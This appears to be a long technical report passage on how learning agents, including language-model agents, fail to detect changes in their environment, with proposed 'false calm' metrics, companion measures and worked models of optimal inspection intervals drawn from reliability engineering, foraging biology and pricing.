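Some agents cope with changes during an episode. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), agents received a new goal partway through a test episode, which had never happened in training. They did almost as well as agents whose memory the researchers reset at that point, but they were told the new goal, so they had nothing to find out. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained an intrinsic reward over many simulated lifetimes in which the payoffs swapped partway through. New agents that learned from this reward chose more randomly before the swap and recovered quickly after it. The type of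 network doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer can match the best possible growth rate of dynamic regret in changing bandit problems.

### Information that the agent cannot use

If training rewards only the final result, an agent that asks a good question but fails because it misuses the answer gets no credit for the question. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can trap an agent in a state where it neither seeks useful information nor learns to use it.

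An agent's work can be divided into action selection, which determines what it asks, and belief tracking, which determines how it updates its beliefs. Suppose a medical agent asks which medicines a patient takes and learns that the patient has taken isoniazid for six months. If the agent fails to connect this with the symptoms, it gives the wrong diagnosis and receives no reward, so training does not favour asking the question. As the agent asks fewer useful questions, it gets fewer useful answers to practise on, so its belief tracking stays weak too.

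Zou and colleagues observed this in two tasks, estimating a user's preferences and diagnosing patients. Rewards rose during training, but the questions became no more informative. When the researchers kept the questions the same and had a stronger system interpret the answers, informative questions were much more closely linked to reward. Replacing every answer from the patients with "Unknown" lowered the diagnosis score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training, but only from 61.00 to 55.50 afterwards. The trained agent was better at the task but relied less on what patients told it, and it stuck to its initial judgement more often.

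Their theorem concerns an agent that is weak at both action selection and belief tracking. Under several technical assumptions, one training step can improve action selection by at most an amount proportional to the current strength of belief tracking. The limit for belief tracking depends on the current strength of both skills. When both are close to zero, each step can therefore improve them very little. The theorem gives a minimum time to escape this state but does not rule out escape.

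The proposed remedy, AREW, adjusts the credit for each step. It labels a question +1 if it drew out new information and −1 if it did not. It labels a belief update by whether the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rose or fell, which requires knowing that answer during training. If two of five questions were informative, each informative question gains 1/2 and each of the others loses 1/3, with both amounts multiplied by a chosen weight. The corrections add up to zero, so they move credit between steps and leave the final reward unchanged.

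The table shows average test scores on seven datasets for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model.

| Task | Untrained | PPO | PPO with AREW, questions only | PPO with AREW, questions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 attributes per question | 15.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Preferences, 3 attributes per question | 10.0 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Preferences, all 8 attributes | 2.7 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 47.9 |
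| Preferences, all 6 attributes | 4.2 | 32.0 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| Medical diagnosis | 39.0 | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 24.3 | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the full version of AREW beat plain PPO on all seven datasets, by 6 to 67 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, without extra training, still scored higher on diagnosis, at 74.7. AREW also helped with GRPO and GSPO, two training methods that compare groups of attempts.

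The reason for these gains is less certain. In theory, AREW helps only if its labels are right more than half the time. Yet when the researchers flipped each label with a probability of one half, making the labels no better than chance, the score on preferences with three attributes was still 30.3, against 18.3 for plain PPO. Scores also varied irregularly as the share of flipped labels increased, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the effect.

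The patient's illness and the user's preferences don't change during a conversation, so self-locking is a failure to investigate fixed facts. It could still affect whether an agent resumes inquiry after a change, because an agent that cannot use an inspection report gains nothing from ordering another inspection.

### Networks that learn less than before

More exploration may not be enough for an agent with a neural network, because the network can progressively lose its ability to learn from new data. An agent with this problem, called loss of plasticity, may resume exploring and collect good evidence but still learn poorly from it. The slow recovery of the Q-learning program on the nine-by-nine grid had a different cause, because the program stored its estimates in a table.

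Abbas and colleagues (2023) and Dohare and colleagues (2024), both cited in *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), studied loss of plasticity in deep reinforcement learning. Most experiments on plasticity have switched abruptly from one task to another. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that real environments often change gradually, and reports that blending one task into the next greatly reduces the loss.

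Plasticity can decline even when the task never changes. According to *AltNet* (2025), this happens because the agent encounters different situations as its behaviour changes, and because its learning targets depend partly on its own predictions, which also change. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) traces the decline to two effects inside the network: the training signal that adjusts its weights gets weaker, and the network can change its outputs in fewer independent ways.

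In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying noise. Methods that preserve plasticity, such as resets, made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew as observations became noisier. Most of the plasticity loss occurred early in training. In the hardest settings, though, the main problem was unstable value estimates. The tasks were fixed, so the study shows only that a network can lose plasticity before any regime change.

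*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports a test with real changes. An agent cycled through four miniature Atari games twenty times, and the channels of its input were shuffled at every switch. A modified training method called AdamO preserved plasticity in this test and in a similar one with other arcade games. In the second test, it also earned more reward than standard methods. The agent kept learning throughout and could see each switch in its input, so it did not need to search for the change.

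Making a network more plastic does not always help. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested agents in environments that drifted continuously, with no clear boundary between tasks. The agents' performance declined mainly because they were unstable, not because they had become too slow to learn.

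## How can false calm be measured?

Most of the experiments described so far scored agents by their reward. An operator who runs a cracked machine earns as much as before until it fails, so a measure of false calm has to count something other than reward. The measure below was created for this report and is not a standard one.

Suppose an agent's surroundings change at a known step, in a way that alters what it should do. The measure counts the steps at which the agent neither probes nor thinks the new regime likely, from the change until the agent discovers it, and divides them by all the steps after the change:

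false calm = (1/N) × Σ [no probe at step t, and p(t) ≤ θ]

Here N is the number of steps after the change, p(t) is the probability the agent assigns to the new regime, and θ is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the steps between the change and its discovery.

Each condition rules out a case that looks like false calm but isn't. The change must matter to the decision, because an operator has no reason to look for a crack in a decorative panel. An operator is not calm if they are doing an inspection that could reveal the crack, or if they already think a crack is likely, even without looking again.

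The count ends at discovery because an operator who knows about the crack can stop looking. The experimenter must decide in advance what counts as discovery, such as the agent's first report of a crack. Coming across the evidence is too weak a criterion, because an agent can do so without using it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of language-model agents. On one set of tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%.

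The denominator counts all the steps after the change, not just those up to discovery. Otherwise an operator who found the crack on the tenth day, after nine days without looking, would score 90%, almost as high as one who never found it.

### Choosing the threshold

A natural threshold is the probability at which the agent should act differently. Suppose the machine earns 100 a day when it runs and nothing when it is stopped. Each day a cracked machine runs, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that costs 5 million, so a crack costs 500 a day on average. If the operator can only run the machine or stop it, they should stop it once the probability of a crack exceeds 100/500, or 0.2.

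The choice of threshold can decide the result. Suppose an operator last inspected a machine on day 100 and thinks that a sound machine has one chance in 1,000 of cracking each day. If we ignore the weak evidence from normal output, the operator's probability of a crack passes 0.2 on day 324 and 0.5 on day 793. If the machine cracks at the end of day 600 and the operator runs it until day 1,000 without another inspection, false calm is 48% with a threshold of 0.5 and zero with a threshold of 0.2. With the lower threshold, the operator is still at fault, but for running a machine they think is too dangerous to run, not for what they believe. Results at two or three thresholds are therefore more informative than a result at one.

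### Four operators over 1,000 days

In the table, the part again cracks at the end of day 600, which leaves 400 days. Inspections take place at the end of the day and always detect an existing crack. When the machine is sound, 1% of inspections give a false alarm, and a mechanic clears the machine the same day. The operators trust a clean inspection completely until the next inspection. Operators who find the real crack stop both the machine and the inspections.

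| Operator | False calm | Detection delay | Inspections | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects every tenth day and finds the crack on day 610 | 2.25% | 10 days | 61 | 0.6 |
| Gives up after 20 early inspections | 100% | More than 400 days | 20 | 0.2 |
| Inspects every day | 0% | 1 day | 601 | 6 |
| Inspects every day but blames the gauge | 0% | More than 400 days | 1,000 | 0 |

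The tenth-day operator is in false calm from day 601 to day 609, or 9 days out of 400. Daily inspection reduces the score to zero, but it takes about ten times as many inspections and produces ten times as many false alarms. The operator who blames the gauge never finds the crack but also scores zero, because false calm measures a failure to look and this operator looks constantly. Judged by false alarms alone, the two operators who miss the crack do best. An operator convinced from the first day that the machine was cracked would have no false calm, no delay and no inspections, but would have kept a sound machine idle for 600 days.

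### Companion measures

Detection delay is hard to average when some agents never detect the change, and a common practice is to leave those runs out. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), for example, computes detection time only over detected changes. A detector that immediately caught one change in a hundred and missed the rest would get a perfect detection time, so the framework measures missed changes separately.

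*Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2026) uses a better method from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. Statisticians call these patients' survival times censored, because they are known only to be at least as long as the time observed. A run that ends before the agent detects the change is censored in the same way.

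The method estimates S(t), the probability that the agent has not yet detected the change t steps after it happened. S starts at 1. At each delay where a detection occurs, the method multiplies S by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of runs with a detection at that delay and n is the number of runs that had lasted that long without one. The average delay is the area under the curve of S(t).

Suppose an agent detects the change after 10 steps in one run and after 100 in another, while two other runs end without a detection after 50 and 400 steps. S falls to 0.75 at step 10. At step 100 the agent detects the change in one of the two remaining runs, so S halves to 0.375. The area up to step 400 is 10 + 67.5 + 112.5 = 190 steps, while the average of the two detections alone is 55. Even 190 is too low, because S has not reached zero when the data end. Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that cutting runs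 short biases both averages downwards, the usual one at least as much as theirs. They assume that the time at which a run ends is unrelated to how close the agent was to a detection. This assumption does not hold if a crack becomes noticeable only just before the machine fails and the failure ends the run.

The missed-change rate is the share of changes the agent has not detected by the end of the run, or within a delay set by the experimenter. It should be reported with the number of false alarms, because a detector can keep either figure low by doing badly on the other. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes a detector that raised very few false alarms over 30 days without a change, but also missed almost all the changes in the other tests. Repeated alarms should be counted separately. If the daily inspector reported the same crack every evening, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*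 (2026) would class the later reports as repeats, not false alarms.

Post-change regret is dynamic regret summed from the change onward. Running the cracked machine loses 400 a day on average, while stopping it loses nothing, so post-change regret is 4,000 for the tenth-day operator and 160,000 for the one who gave up. Run and Ding also recommend recovery time, the number of steps until the agent's payoff comes close to that of an agent that knows the current regime.

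Comparing the probe rate before and after the change shows whether anything prompted the agent to look again. The operator who inspects every tenth day keeps the same rate after day 600 until the discovery, because the schedule is fixed. A rise after the change but before the discovery suggests that the agent's ordinary observations contained a clue. The earlier rate should come from the period just before the change, because a longer average could hide that the agent tested heavily at the start and then stopped.

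An agent can also probe a great deal without repeating any of its old tests, though a repeated test gives the most direct comparison between before and after the change. Wang and colleagues count how many distinct tests from before the change an agent runs again afterwards. An agent that tested more beforehand has more to repeat, so the count should be divided by the number of earlier tests. Across the eight models, those that repeated more tests were clearly better at identifying the change, but the link was no longer statistically significant after this correction.

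### Suffix failures

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, devised an earlier measure of giving up too soon. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play a five-armed bandit problem in which the best arm paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. Their measure, the suffix failure frequency, is the share of runs in which the agent never picks the best arm from round t to the end.

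In 5 of 10 runs of 100 rounds each, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt never picked the best arm in the second half, which is a suffix failure. This happened in 2% of runs with a standard upper-confidence-bound rule and 48% with a greedy rule, which always picks the arm with the best average so far. The problem did not show up in the reward. GPT-4's median reward was higher than that of the upper-confidence-bound rule, because the runs that happened to settle on the best arm did very well and 100 rounds were too few for the others to fall far behind. In a test of 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs had suffix failures and the reward was clearly worse.

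Krishnamurthy and colleagues also measured the opposite fault. They multiplied the share of rounds spent on the least-used arm by the number of arms, so an agent that uses every arm equally scores 1. With two versions of the prompt, GPT-4 had no suffix failures but scored 0.41 and 0.49, against 0.18 for the upper-confidence-bound rule. It avoided giving up too soon by spreading its choices too evenly, much as the daily inspector avoids false calm by inspecting all the time.

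The payoffs in these experiments never changed, so suffix failures there show that an agent missed a good option, not that it missed a change. But the measure is easy to adapt to changing payoffs. If café B becomes the better one after day 600, a worker who never eats there again has a suffix failure from day 601. Since she can only probe B by eating there, this is almost the same as false calm of 100%.

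### How the measurements can mislead

Average reward can favour the wrong agent when the harm is rare. The operator who gave up after 20 inspections has a 96% chance of reaching day 1,000 without a failure and earning 100,000. The tenth-day operator stops the machine on day 610 and earns about 61,000. An experimenter who ran the first operator 20 times would have a 45% chance of seeing no failure, although that operator's true average is a loss of roughly 100,000. The experimenter knows the expected payoffs and can avoid this problem by calculating regret from them. An average over the whole run can mislead even when losses are frequent, because a strong start can hide a collapse after the change. Run and Ding therefore ask for the whole curve, from before the change through the drop and the recovery.

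An agent's stated belief can also differ from its behaviour. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines runs in which language-model agents went wrong. In 68 of them, evidence against the mistake appeared before its effects did. The agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19. *AgentPerturb* (2026) gives each failed run two labels, one for the strongest sign of awareness and one for what the agent did at the first visible error. False calm can likewise be measured in two ways, using either the probability that the agent states or the probability that its actions imply.

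Asking an agent for a probability risks prompting it to check. Wang and colleagues kept their questions and the answers out of the history the agents saw afterwards.

A score calculated from the agent's own observations misses the same problems the agent does, so it can report that all is well when it isn't. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested such monitors on four simulated walking robots. Each monitor compared the robot's observations with a learned model's predictions and raised an alarm when the errors became unusual. After 300 normal steps, Hong gradually distorted the robot's readings of its own speed. The monitors detected steadily growing distortion if it grew faster than a certain rate, but none detected distortion that rose and fell in a regular wave, at any strength tested. Size partly explains this difference, because at the same setting the steady distortion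 ended up 700 times as large as the wave's peak.

One robot, the one-legged Hopper, often fell before any monitor reacted, which Hong calls "collapse before awareness". At one strength of distortion, it fell an average of 25 steps after the onset, and no monitor fired because the monitors needed about 50 steps of data. Hong measures this with the survival gap, the time of collapse minus the time of detection, which is negative when the fall comes first. A more accurate prediction model did not remove the problem. However, Hopper fell in about half of its runs even with almost no distortion, so the distortion did not cause every fall. The distortion also changed the robot's sensor readings while the world stayed the same, whereas in the inspection example the machine changes and the readings do not. The experiment still shows why detection delay should be reported together with failures, because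 an average over detected cases would leave out the runs in which the robot fell first.

### Control conditions

A low score after a change can have several causes. The agent may never have learned the old rule, or it may have failed to look for the change, notice it or learn the new rule. Four variations on the same test help to tell these faults apart.

| Variation | Likely fault if the agent does much better |
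|---|---|
| The rule never changes | Handling change, not learning the rule in the first place |
| The experimenter supplies the evidence | Gathering useful evidence |
| Probes are compulsory | Probing too little |
| The experimenter announces the change | Noticing that something has changed |

The version without a change also shows how often the agent raises false alarms and how much it would probe anyway. Wang and colleagues ran the first three variations. Their weakest models gained less than one point when the rule stayed the same, so these models had learned too little for a change to disrupt. Supplying evidence is an imperfect control because it can alter how much the agent probes. One model did worse with the extra evidence, and it also cut its own probing the most.

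*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) provides the closest published comparison for the fourth variation. It tested language-model agents that could search the web. A direct question asked whether a certain person was still alive. An indirect one asked whom to invite to a future event, for which that person had been an obvious choice until their recent death. Agents making a thorough effort nearly always answered the direct question correctly, but their accuracy on the indirect one was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points. To rule out correct answers that left the dead person out by chance, the study kept only requests for which the agent had named that person every time with search switched off. The direct question points to the possible change without announcing it, so it tests whether the agent can find the change, not whether it can adjust once it knows.

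Run and Ding suggest a stricter test for agents that adapt only through the history in their context. The experimenter places the agent in the same situation after the change with four different histories: none, current evidence only, current evidence mixed with old evidence, and the agent's own record cut off at the change. If the agent does well with the cut-off record but badly when it has to find the cut-off point itself, it is weak at detecting the change or managing old evidence. The drop in performance from current evidence to mixed evidence measures how much outdated information misleads the agent. The old evidence should be the kind that served the agent well before the change, since weak evidence is too easy to ignore. They also suggest restoring the old regime later to identify agents that recover by forgetting everything.

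These comparisons mean little if the test itself is faulty. Kadu, Gopal and Singh (2026), in *EnvOS*, point out that an agent may appear to miss a change because the change never took effect, the agent had no way of receiving it, or the grader was faulty. Before any agent runs, their system checks that the change happens as planned, that the task remains solvable and that the grader can tell right behaviour from wrong. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, also confirm that each altered task still has a solution before they compare it with the original. A test of false calm must also check that at least one available probe would give a different result after the change, because otherwise no amount of probing could reveal it.

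## When is another probe worth its cost?

An inspection is wasted if the operator will do the same thing whatever the result. The machine in the earlier example earns 100 a day while it is sound and loses an average of 400 a day while it is cracked. Each morning the operator decides whether to run it.

| | Machine sound | Machine cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | −400 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability of a crack, running has an expected payoff of 100 − 500p, which gives the same threshold of 0.2 as before. An operator who looks first runs only a sound machine and expects 100(1 − p). The value of information is the difference between this figure and the payoff of the better choice without a look:

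value of an inspection = 400p if p is at most 0.2, and 100(1 − p) if p is higher.

The inspection is worth 4 when p is 0.01, because it saves 400 in one case out of a hundred. Its value peaks at 80 when p is 0.2, where the operator has no reason to prefer running to stopping. At a p of 0.9 its value is only 10, because the operator would stop the machine without an inspection, and inspecting helps only in the unlikely case that the machine is sound. An operator who is already certain either way gains nothing from inspecting. These figures assume that the operator uses the answer for one day, and an answer that stays useful for longer is worth more.

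An uncertain operator may also gain nothing from a probe. Suppose the inspection is replaced by a cheap gauge that reads "bad" on 90% of cracked machines and 10% of sound ones. If p starts at 0.01, a bad reading raises it eightfold, to 0.083. That is still below 0.2, so the operator runs the machine whatever the gauge shows, and the reading has no value even if it is free. Two bad readings with independent errors would raise p to 0.45, which is enough to stop the machine. The pair is worth 2.25, but an operator who valued each reading separately would never pay for the first.

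### How doubt returns

A perfect inspection that finds no crack sets p to zero, where it stays if the machine cannot change. Now suppose that the danger arises with probability h per step and remains until somebody removes it. The probability that it is present t steps after a clean inspection is

1 − (1 − h)^t.

With h at 0.004, this is 3.9% after ten steps, 33% after a hundred and 50% after about 173. An agent that expects change therefore has a reason to probe again, even if it has observed nothing new.

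Change also makes old observations less useful. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (Shaiderman and Solan, 2026) gives the example of a navy tracking a submarine that moves every day. Each day the navy searches one sector and learns only whether the submarine is there, and on the last day it has to name the right sector. In one two-state example, the best chance of a correct final guess is 66.7% with no earlier look and 61.1% with one, and it falls towards 60% as the number of looks grows. This contrasts with David Blackwell's classic principle that a more informative signal is worth at least as much as a less informative one, whatever the decision.

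Accuracy falls because each extra look postpones the final guess by a day, not because of the look itself. In this example, state 1 lasts into the next day with a probability of two thirds, and state 2 changes to state 1 half the time, so state 1 is always at least as good a guess as state 2, whatever the agent saw the day before. Looking therefore doesn't improve the guess, and an agent that never looked would also be right 61.1% of the time on the second day. The forecast gets harder as more time passes from the starting point. If the date of the decision is fixed, a free look cannot make the agent worse off.

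Shaiderman and Solan call this case non-stationary, but they use the word differently from bandit researchers. The rule that moves the state never changes, but the starting probabilities differ from the long-run share of time the system spends in each state. When the starting probabilities match those shares, starting the search earlier never lowers the chance of a correct guess, though the benefit of starting even earlier soon fades. If there are k states, looks after the first m can raise that chance by at most (1 − 1/k)^m. In one four-state example, looks beyond the second add nothing. These results concern a single decision on a known date, whereas the operator has to decide every day whether to run the machine.

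### The best interval between inspections

Suppose that an inspection costs c and restores safety if it finds danger, and that undetected danger costs L per step. An operator who inspects every n steps pays c/n per step for inspections. The probability that danger arises between two inspections is about hn. It is equally likely to arise early or late in the interval, so it lasts about n/2 steps on average before the operator finds it. The expected loss is therefore L × hn × n/2 per interval, or Lhn/2 per step, and in total

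cost per step ≈ c/n + Lhn/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

n = √(2c/(hL)).

With c = 1, L = 5 and h = 0.004, the best interval is √(2/0.02) = 10 steps, and the cost is 0.10 for inspections plus 0.10 for undetected danger. The table gives the cost of other intervals, correcting for hn's overstatement of the probability of danger when the interval is long.

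| Inspect every | Inspections, per step | Undetected danger, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 steps | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 56 steps | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Never | 0 | approaches 5 | approaches 5 |

An operator who compares the cost of an inspection with the expected loss on the next step alone will inspect every 56 steps. The expected loss is 5 times the probability of danger, so it reaches the inspection cost of 1 only when that probability reaches 20%, which takes 56 steps. The operator then pays 0.54 per step, nearly three times the minimum, because the comparison ignores that an inspection lowers the risk on every step until the next inspection.

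A correct rule can still use the expected loss on the next step, but should compare it instead with the whole policy's average cost per step, here 0.20. The operator should wait while the expected loss is below that average and inspect once it reaches it. The probability of danger at that point is just 4%, so an operator who follows the rule will find nothing in nearly all inspections.

Reliability engineers reason the same way about failures that only an inspection can reveal. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) reviews the best-known model, by Barlow and colleagues, and several simpler approximations. In Kaio and Osaki's own approximation, the number of inspections per unit of time is √(hL/(2c)), which gives the same interval as above. For a part that becomes more likely to fail as it wears, h is the current failure rate, so the inspections get closer together. In one example,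 for a part with an average life of 200 time units, the best schedule puts the first inspection at 123, followed by gaps of 77, 70 and 67. The square-root approximation costs less than half a percent more than this schedule.

The loss L is easy to state when a danger does constant harm, but a hidden fault often does harm only when something else happens, as when a fire breaks out and the smoke alarm is broken. For such faults, *Shock model*, a set of notes on testing hidden functions, multiplies the cost of an accident by the rate at which the function is needed. If a fire breaks out once in 10,000 days and costs an extra 50,000 when the alarm is broken, L is 5 a day.

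The formula also assumes that an agent can restore safety quickly and without further losses. If the agent has to relearn a task after finding a change, its losses can be much larger.

### Getting the change rate wrong

Because of the square root, moderate errors in estimating h do little harm. An operator who believes h is 0.001, a quarter of its true value, inspects every 20 steps instead of every 10, which raises the cost per step from 0.20 to 0.24. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, the interval is 100 steps and the cost per step is 0.89.

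If the operator estimates h as zero, the formula gives an infinite interval. The operator then never inspects again after the first clean result, and the cost rises towards 5 per step, or 25 times the minimum. Overestimating h can raise the cost to no more than 1.01 per step, because the operator cannot inspect more than once per step. If the operator does not know h, it is therefore safer to guess too high.

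Experience can make the estimate less accurate. With h at 0.004, about one operator in seven would go 500 steps without any danger arising. Such an operator has good reason to lower the estimate and inspect less, and will then collect less of the evidence that could correct it. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* derives a minimax schedule, one that minimizes the worst possible expected cost, for cases where the probability of failure is unknown.

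Sometimes an operator who knows h should still never inspect. In the example, an inspection that restores safety gives an average of 250 safe steps before danger returns, and each safe step saves 5. If an inspection cost more than 1,250, the operator would do better to accept the danger.

Inspections are also unnecessary if the danger soon becomes obvious. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* studies systems that show symptoms only some time after they fail. Suppose that a crack in the inspection example always starts to rattle s steps after it forms, and that the rattle prompts a repair. An inspection then helps only if the crack formed within the last s steps, which has probability of about hs, and it removes the danger s/2 steps earlier on average. It therefore saves about Lhs²/2. This exceeds c only if s is greater than √(2c/(hL)), which is the same expression as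 the best interval. With these numbers, the operator should wait for the rattle if cracks rattle within 10 steps, and otherwise inspect every 10 steps, as if cracks were silent.

### Inspections that can miss the danger

Suppose that an inspection overlooks an existing danger with probability b. The danger then lasts until the next inspection, as before, plus a whole interval for each time that an inspector misses it. The average delay rises from n/2 to

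(n/2) × (1 + b)/(1 − b).

If inspections miss a fraction b of dangers, the best interval between them is shorter by a factor of √((1 + b)/(1 − b)), which agrees with the rule Kaio and Osaki derive. In the example, missing 40% of dangers shortens the best interval from 10 steps to about 6.5 and raises the cost from 0.20 to 0.30 per step.

A clean result also leaves some doubt behind. If the probability of danger was p before the inspection, afterwards it is

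bp / (1 − (1 − b)p).

After a clean probe, the agent therefore has reason to probe again sooner. Kaio and Osaki calculate an inspection schedule for a system with a failure rate of 0.02, an inspection cost of 10, a loss of 4 per unit of time and a miss probability of 0.1. The first inspection comes after 15.1 time units and the later ones every 13.4. Each inspection is due when the probability of failure reaches 26%. That probability starts at zero, but after each clean inspection it restarts at 3.4% because the inspection may have missed a failure.

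De Angelis, Garg and Zhou (2026), in *A Quickest Detection Problem with False Negatives*, prove that a fixed threshold of this kind is also the best rule when the agent has a free but noisy signal between inspections. They give the example of someone who can take their temperature at home every day but has to pay for a medical test. The signal raises or lowers the probability of illness, and the person takes a test whenever that probability reaches the threshold. In their worked illustration, the test misses 40% of cases and the threshold is 79.2%. A negative result lowers the probability only to 60.3%, so the next test may follow soon. On average, the person needs 2.1 tests to detect the illness. The run they show took seven, mostly because the illness began unusually late and the early tests were taken before it started.

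The operator with the silent machine has no such signal, and how quickly an agent can detect a change from a signal alone is a separate problem. De Angelis and colleagues assume that the test never gives a false alarm, that the agent knows how often the test misses, and that the test's errors are independent. Independence is a strong assumption for many inspections. If the crack is somewhere the inspector's lamp cannot reach, ten clean inspections are no more informative than one, but an operator who treats them as independent will be almost certain that the machine is sound.

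### An animal that samples a changing food source

The hidden change is for the worse in the inspection example, but it can also be for the better, as in the biologist David Stephens's model of a foraging animal. The animal can feed at either of two sites. One always offers a middling reward. The other switches at random between rich and poor, and the animal can find out which it is only by going there. When the changing site is rich, the animal should stay, and it will notice when the site turns poor. When the changing site is poor, the animal should feed at the stable one and go back now and then to check.

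The animal makes a sampling error when it visits the changing site while that site is still poor, and an overrun error when it feeds at the stable site after the changing site has become rich. Checking the changing site more often increases sampling errors and reduces overrun errors. Each sampling error loses the animal the difference between the stable and poor rewards, which corresponds to c, and each overrun error loses it the difference between the rich and stable rewards, which corresponds to L.

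Suppose the changing site yields a reward of 1 when rich and 0 when poor, and has a 1% chance of switching between the two at each step. The best interval between checks depends on how much reward the stable site yields.

| Stable site pays | Best interval between checks | Average payoff per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 steps | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 14 steps | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 30 steps | 0.87 |

The square-root formula gives 7, 14 and 28 steps, but it leaves out the chance that the site turns poor again before the animal finds out it was rich.

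Faster change makes the site more likely to have become rich since the last check, but it also shortens rich spells, so finding one is worth less. When the stable site yields 0.8, the best interval between checks falls from 30 steps to 15 as the switching probability rises from 1% to 10%. At 12.5% and above, the animal should never check. The operator in the inspection example should not forgo inspections entirely unless they are extremely expensive, because a crack does not repair itself.

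In *Tracking a fluctuating environment*, Shettleworth, Krebs, Stephens and colleagues (1988) tested a model of this kind on pigeons. The birds moved between feeding sites at the two ends of a chamber called a shuttle-box. The probability of food stayed at an intermediate level at one end and switched at random between high and low at the other. Unlike in the simple version above, a single visit without food therefore did not prove that the fluctuating site had turned poor.

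The pigeons tracked the changes and earned close to the best possible payoff, but their sampling fitted the model less well. Across the experimental conditions, how often they sampled varied in the predicted direction in only some cases, and the amounts were not as predicted. A mechanistic model of the birds' choices that did not assume they were optimising accounted for many of the details.

A near-optimal payoff is weak evidence that an animal weighs the value of information, because many sampling rates yield almost the same average payoff. In the example with a stable reward of 0.5, sampling at twice or half the best rate lowers the average payoff by only about 1%, so a pigeon could follow a crude rule and lose very little. For the same reason, rewards alone push natural selection or a training algorithm only weakly towards the exact best rate.

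*Interruptions to foraging and learning in a changing environment* (1999) models a forager choosing between an option of known, constant value and one with a noisy payoff whose average changes. Predators or bad weather can interrupt the forager at any time. When interruptions are unlikely, the forager should use the uncertain option often. As they become more likely, the best policy switches suddenly to using only the known option. Interruptions make it harder to gather information and keep it up to date, and they increase how much information the forager needs before the uncertain option is worth using.

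### When a trap is the best policy

Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, find a similar jump in the best policy for a monopolist that does not know the current demand for its product. Demand switches at random, and the firm learns about it only from its own sales. The policy that maximises the firm's discounted profits over an unlimited future takes one of two forms, depending on how heavily the firm discounts the future and how often demand switches. In one, the firm experiments to an extreme degree and tracks demand well. In the other, it experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly, and eventually gets trapped in a limited part of the range of actions open to it. A slight rise in impatience can switch the best policy from one form to the other.

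A firm can keep selling and still stop learning. Suppose that a shop sells an average of 100 − 12p units a day at price p in one state of demand, and 60 − 4p in the other. The best prices in the two states are about 4.17 and 7.50. At a price of 5, the shop sells 40 units in either state, so the owner can't tell from sales which state it is in. If the owner thinks the two states are equally likely, 5 is also the price that maximizes expected revenue that day. And if demand is equally likely to switch in either direction, the owner's belief will stay at 50% as long as the price stays at 5. The shop can charge 5 forever and earn an average of 200 a day, while an owner who always knew the state would average about 217.

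The owner could find out which state demand is in by charging 8 for a day. Average sales would be 4 units in one state and 28 in the other, a difference large enough to notice. But expected revenue that day would be only 128, a sacrifice of 72 for knowledge worth about 17 a day. The experiment is well worth it if each state lasts for months, but if demand switches every few days, the knowledge goes out of date before it has earned back the 72. A price of 6 costs only 8 in expected revenue, but sales then differ by just 8 units between the states, and the owner may need many such days to tell that difference from ordinary variation.

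In *Learning about Variable Demand in the Long Run*, Rustichini and Wolinsky (1992) find that even when demand changes at a negligible rate, a monopoly's best policy can differ from an informed monopoly's for a non-negligible share of the time, as long as the firm values later profits less than present ones. In *Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly*, two competing firms learn from the difference between their prices, and they are most likely to experiment when their environment changes fairly often but not too often. Stephens's forager shows the same pattern as the switching probability rises.

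Keskin and Zeevi note in *Chasing Demand* that Keller and Rady, like Rustichini and Wolinsky, assume only two states of demand and a firm that knows how the state changes. The trapped firm, like Barilla's decision-maker, therefore expects change but finds tracking it too expensive. So a high false-calm score does not by itself show that an agent has reasoned badly. To show that, an experimenter also has to work out how often the best policy would have probed at the same costs.

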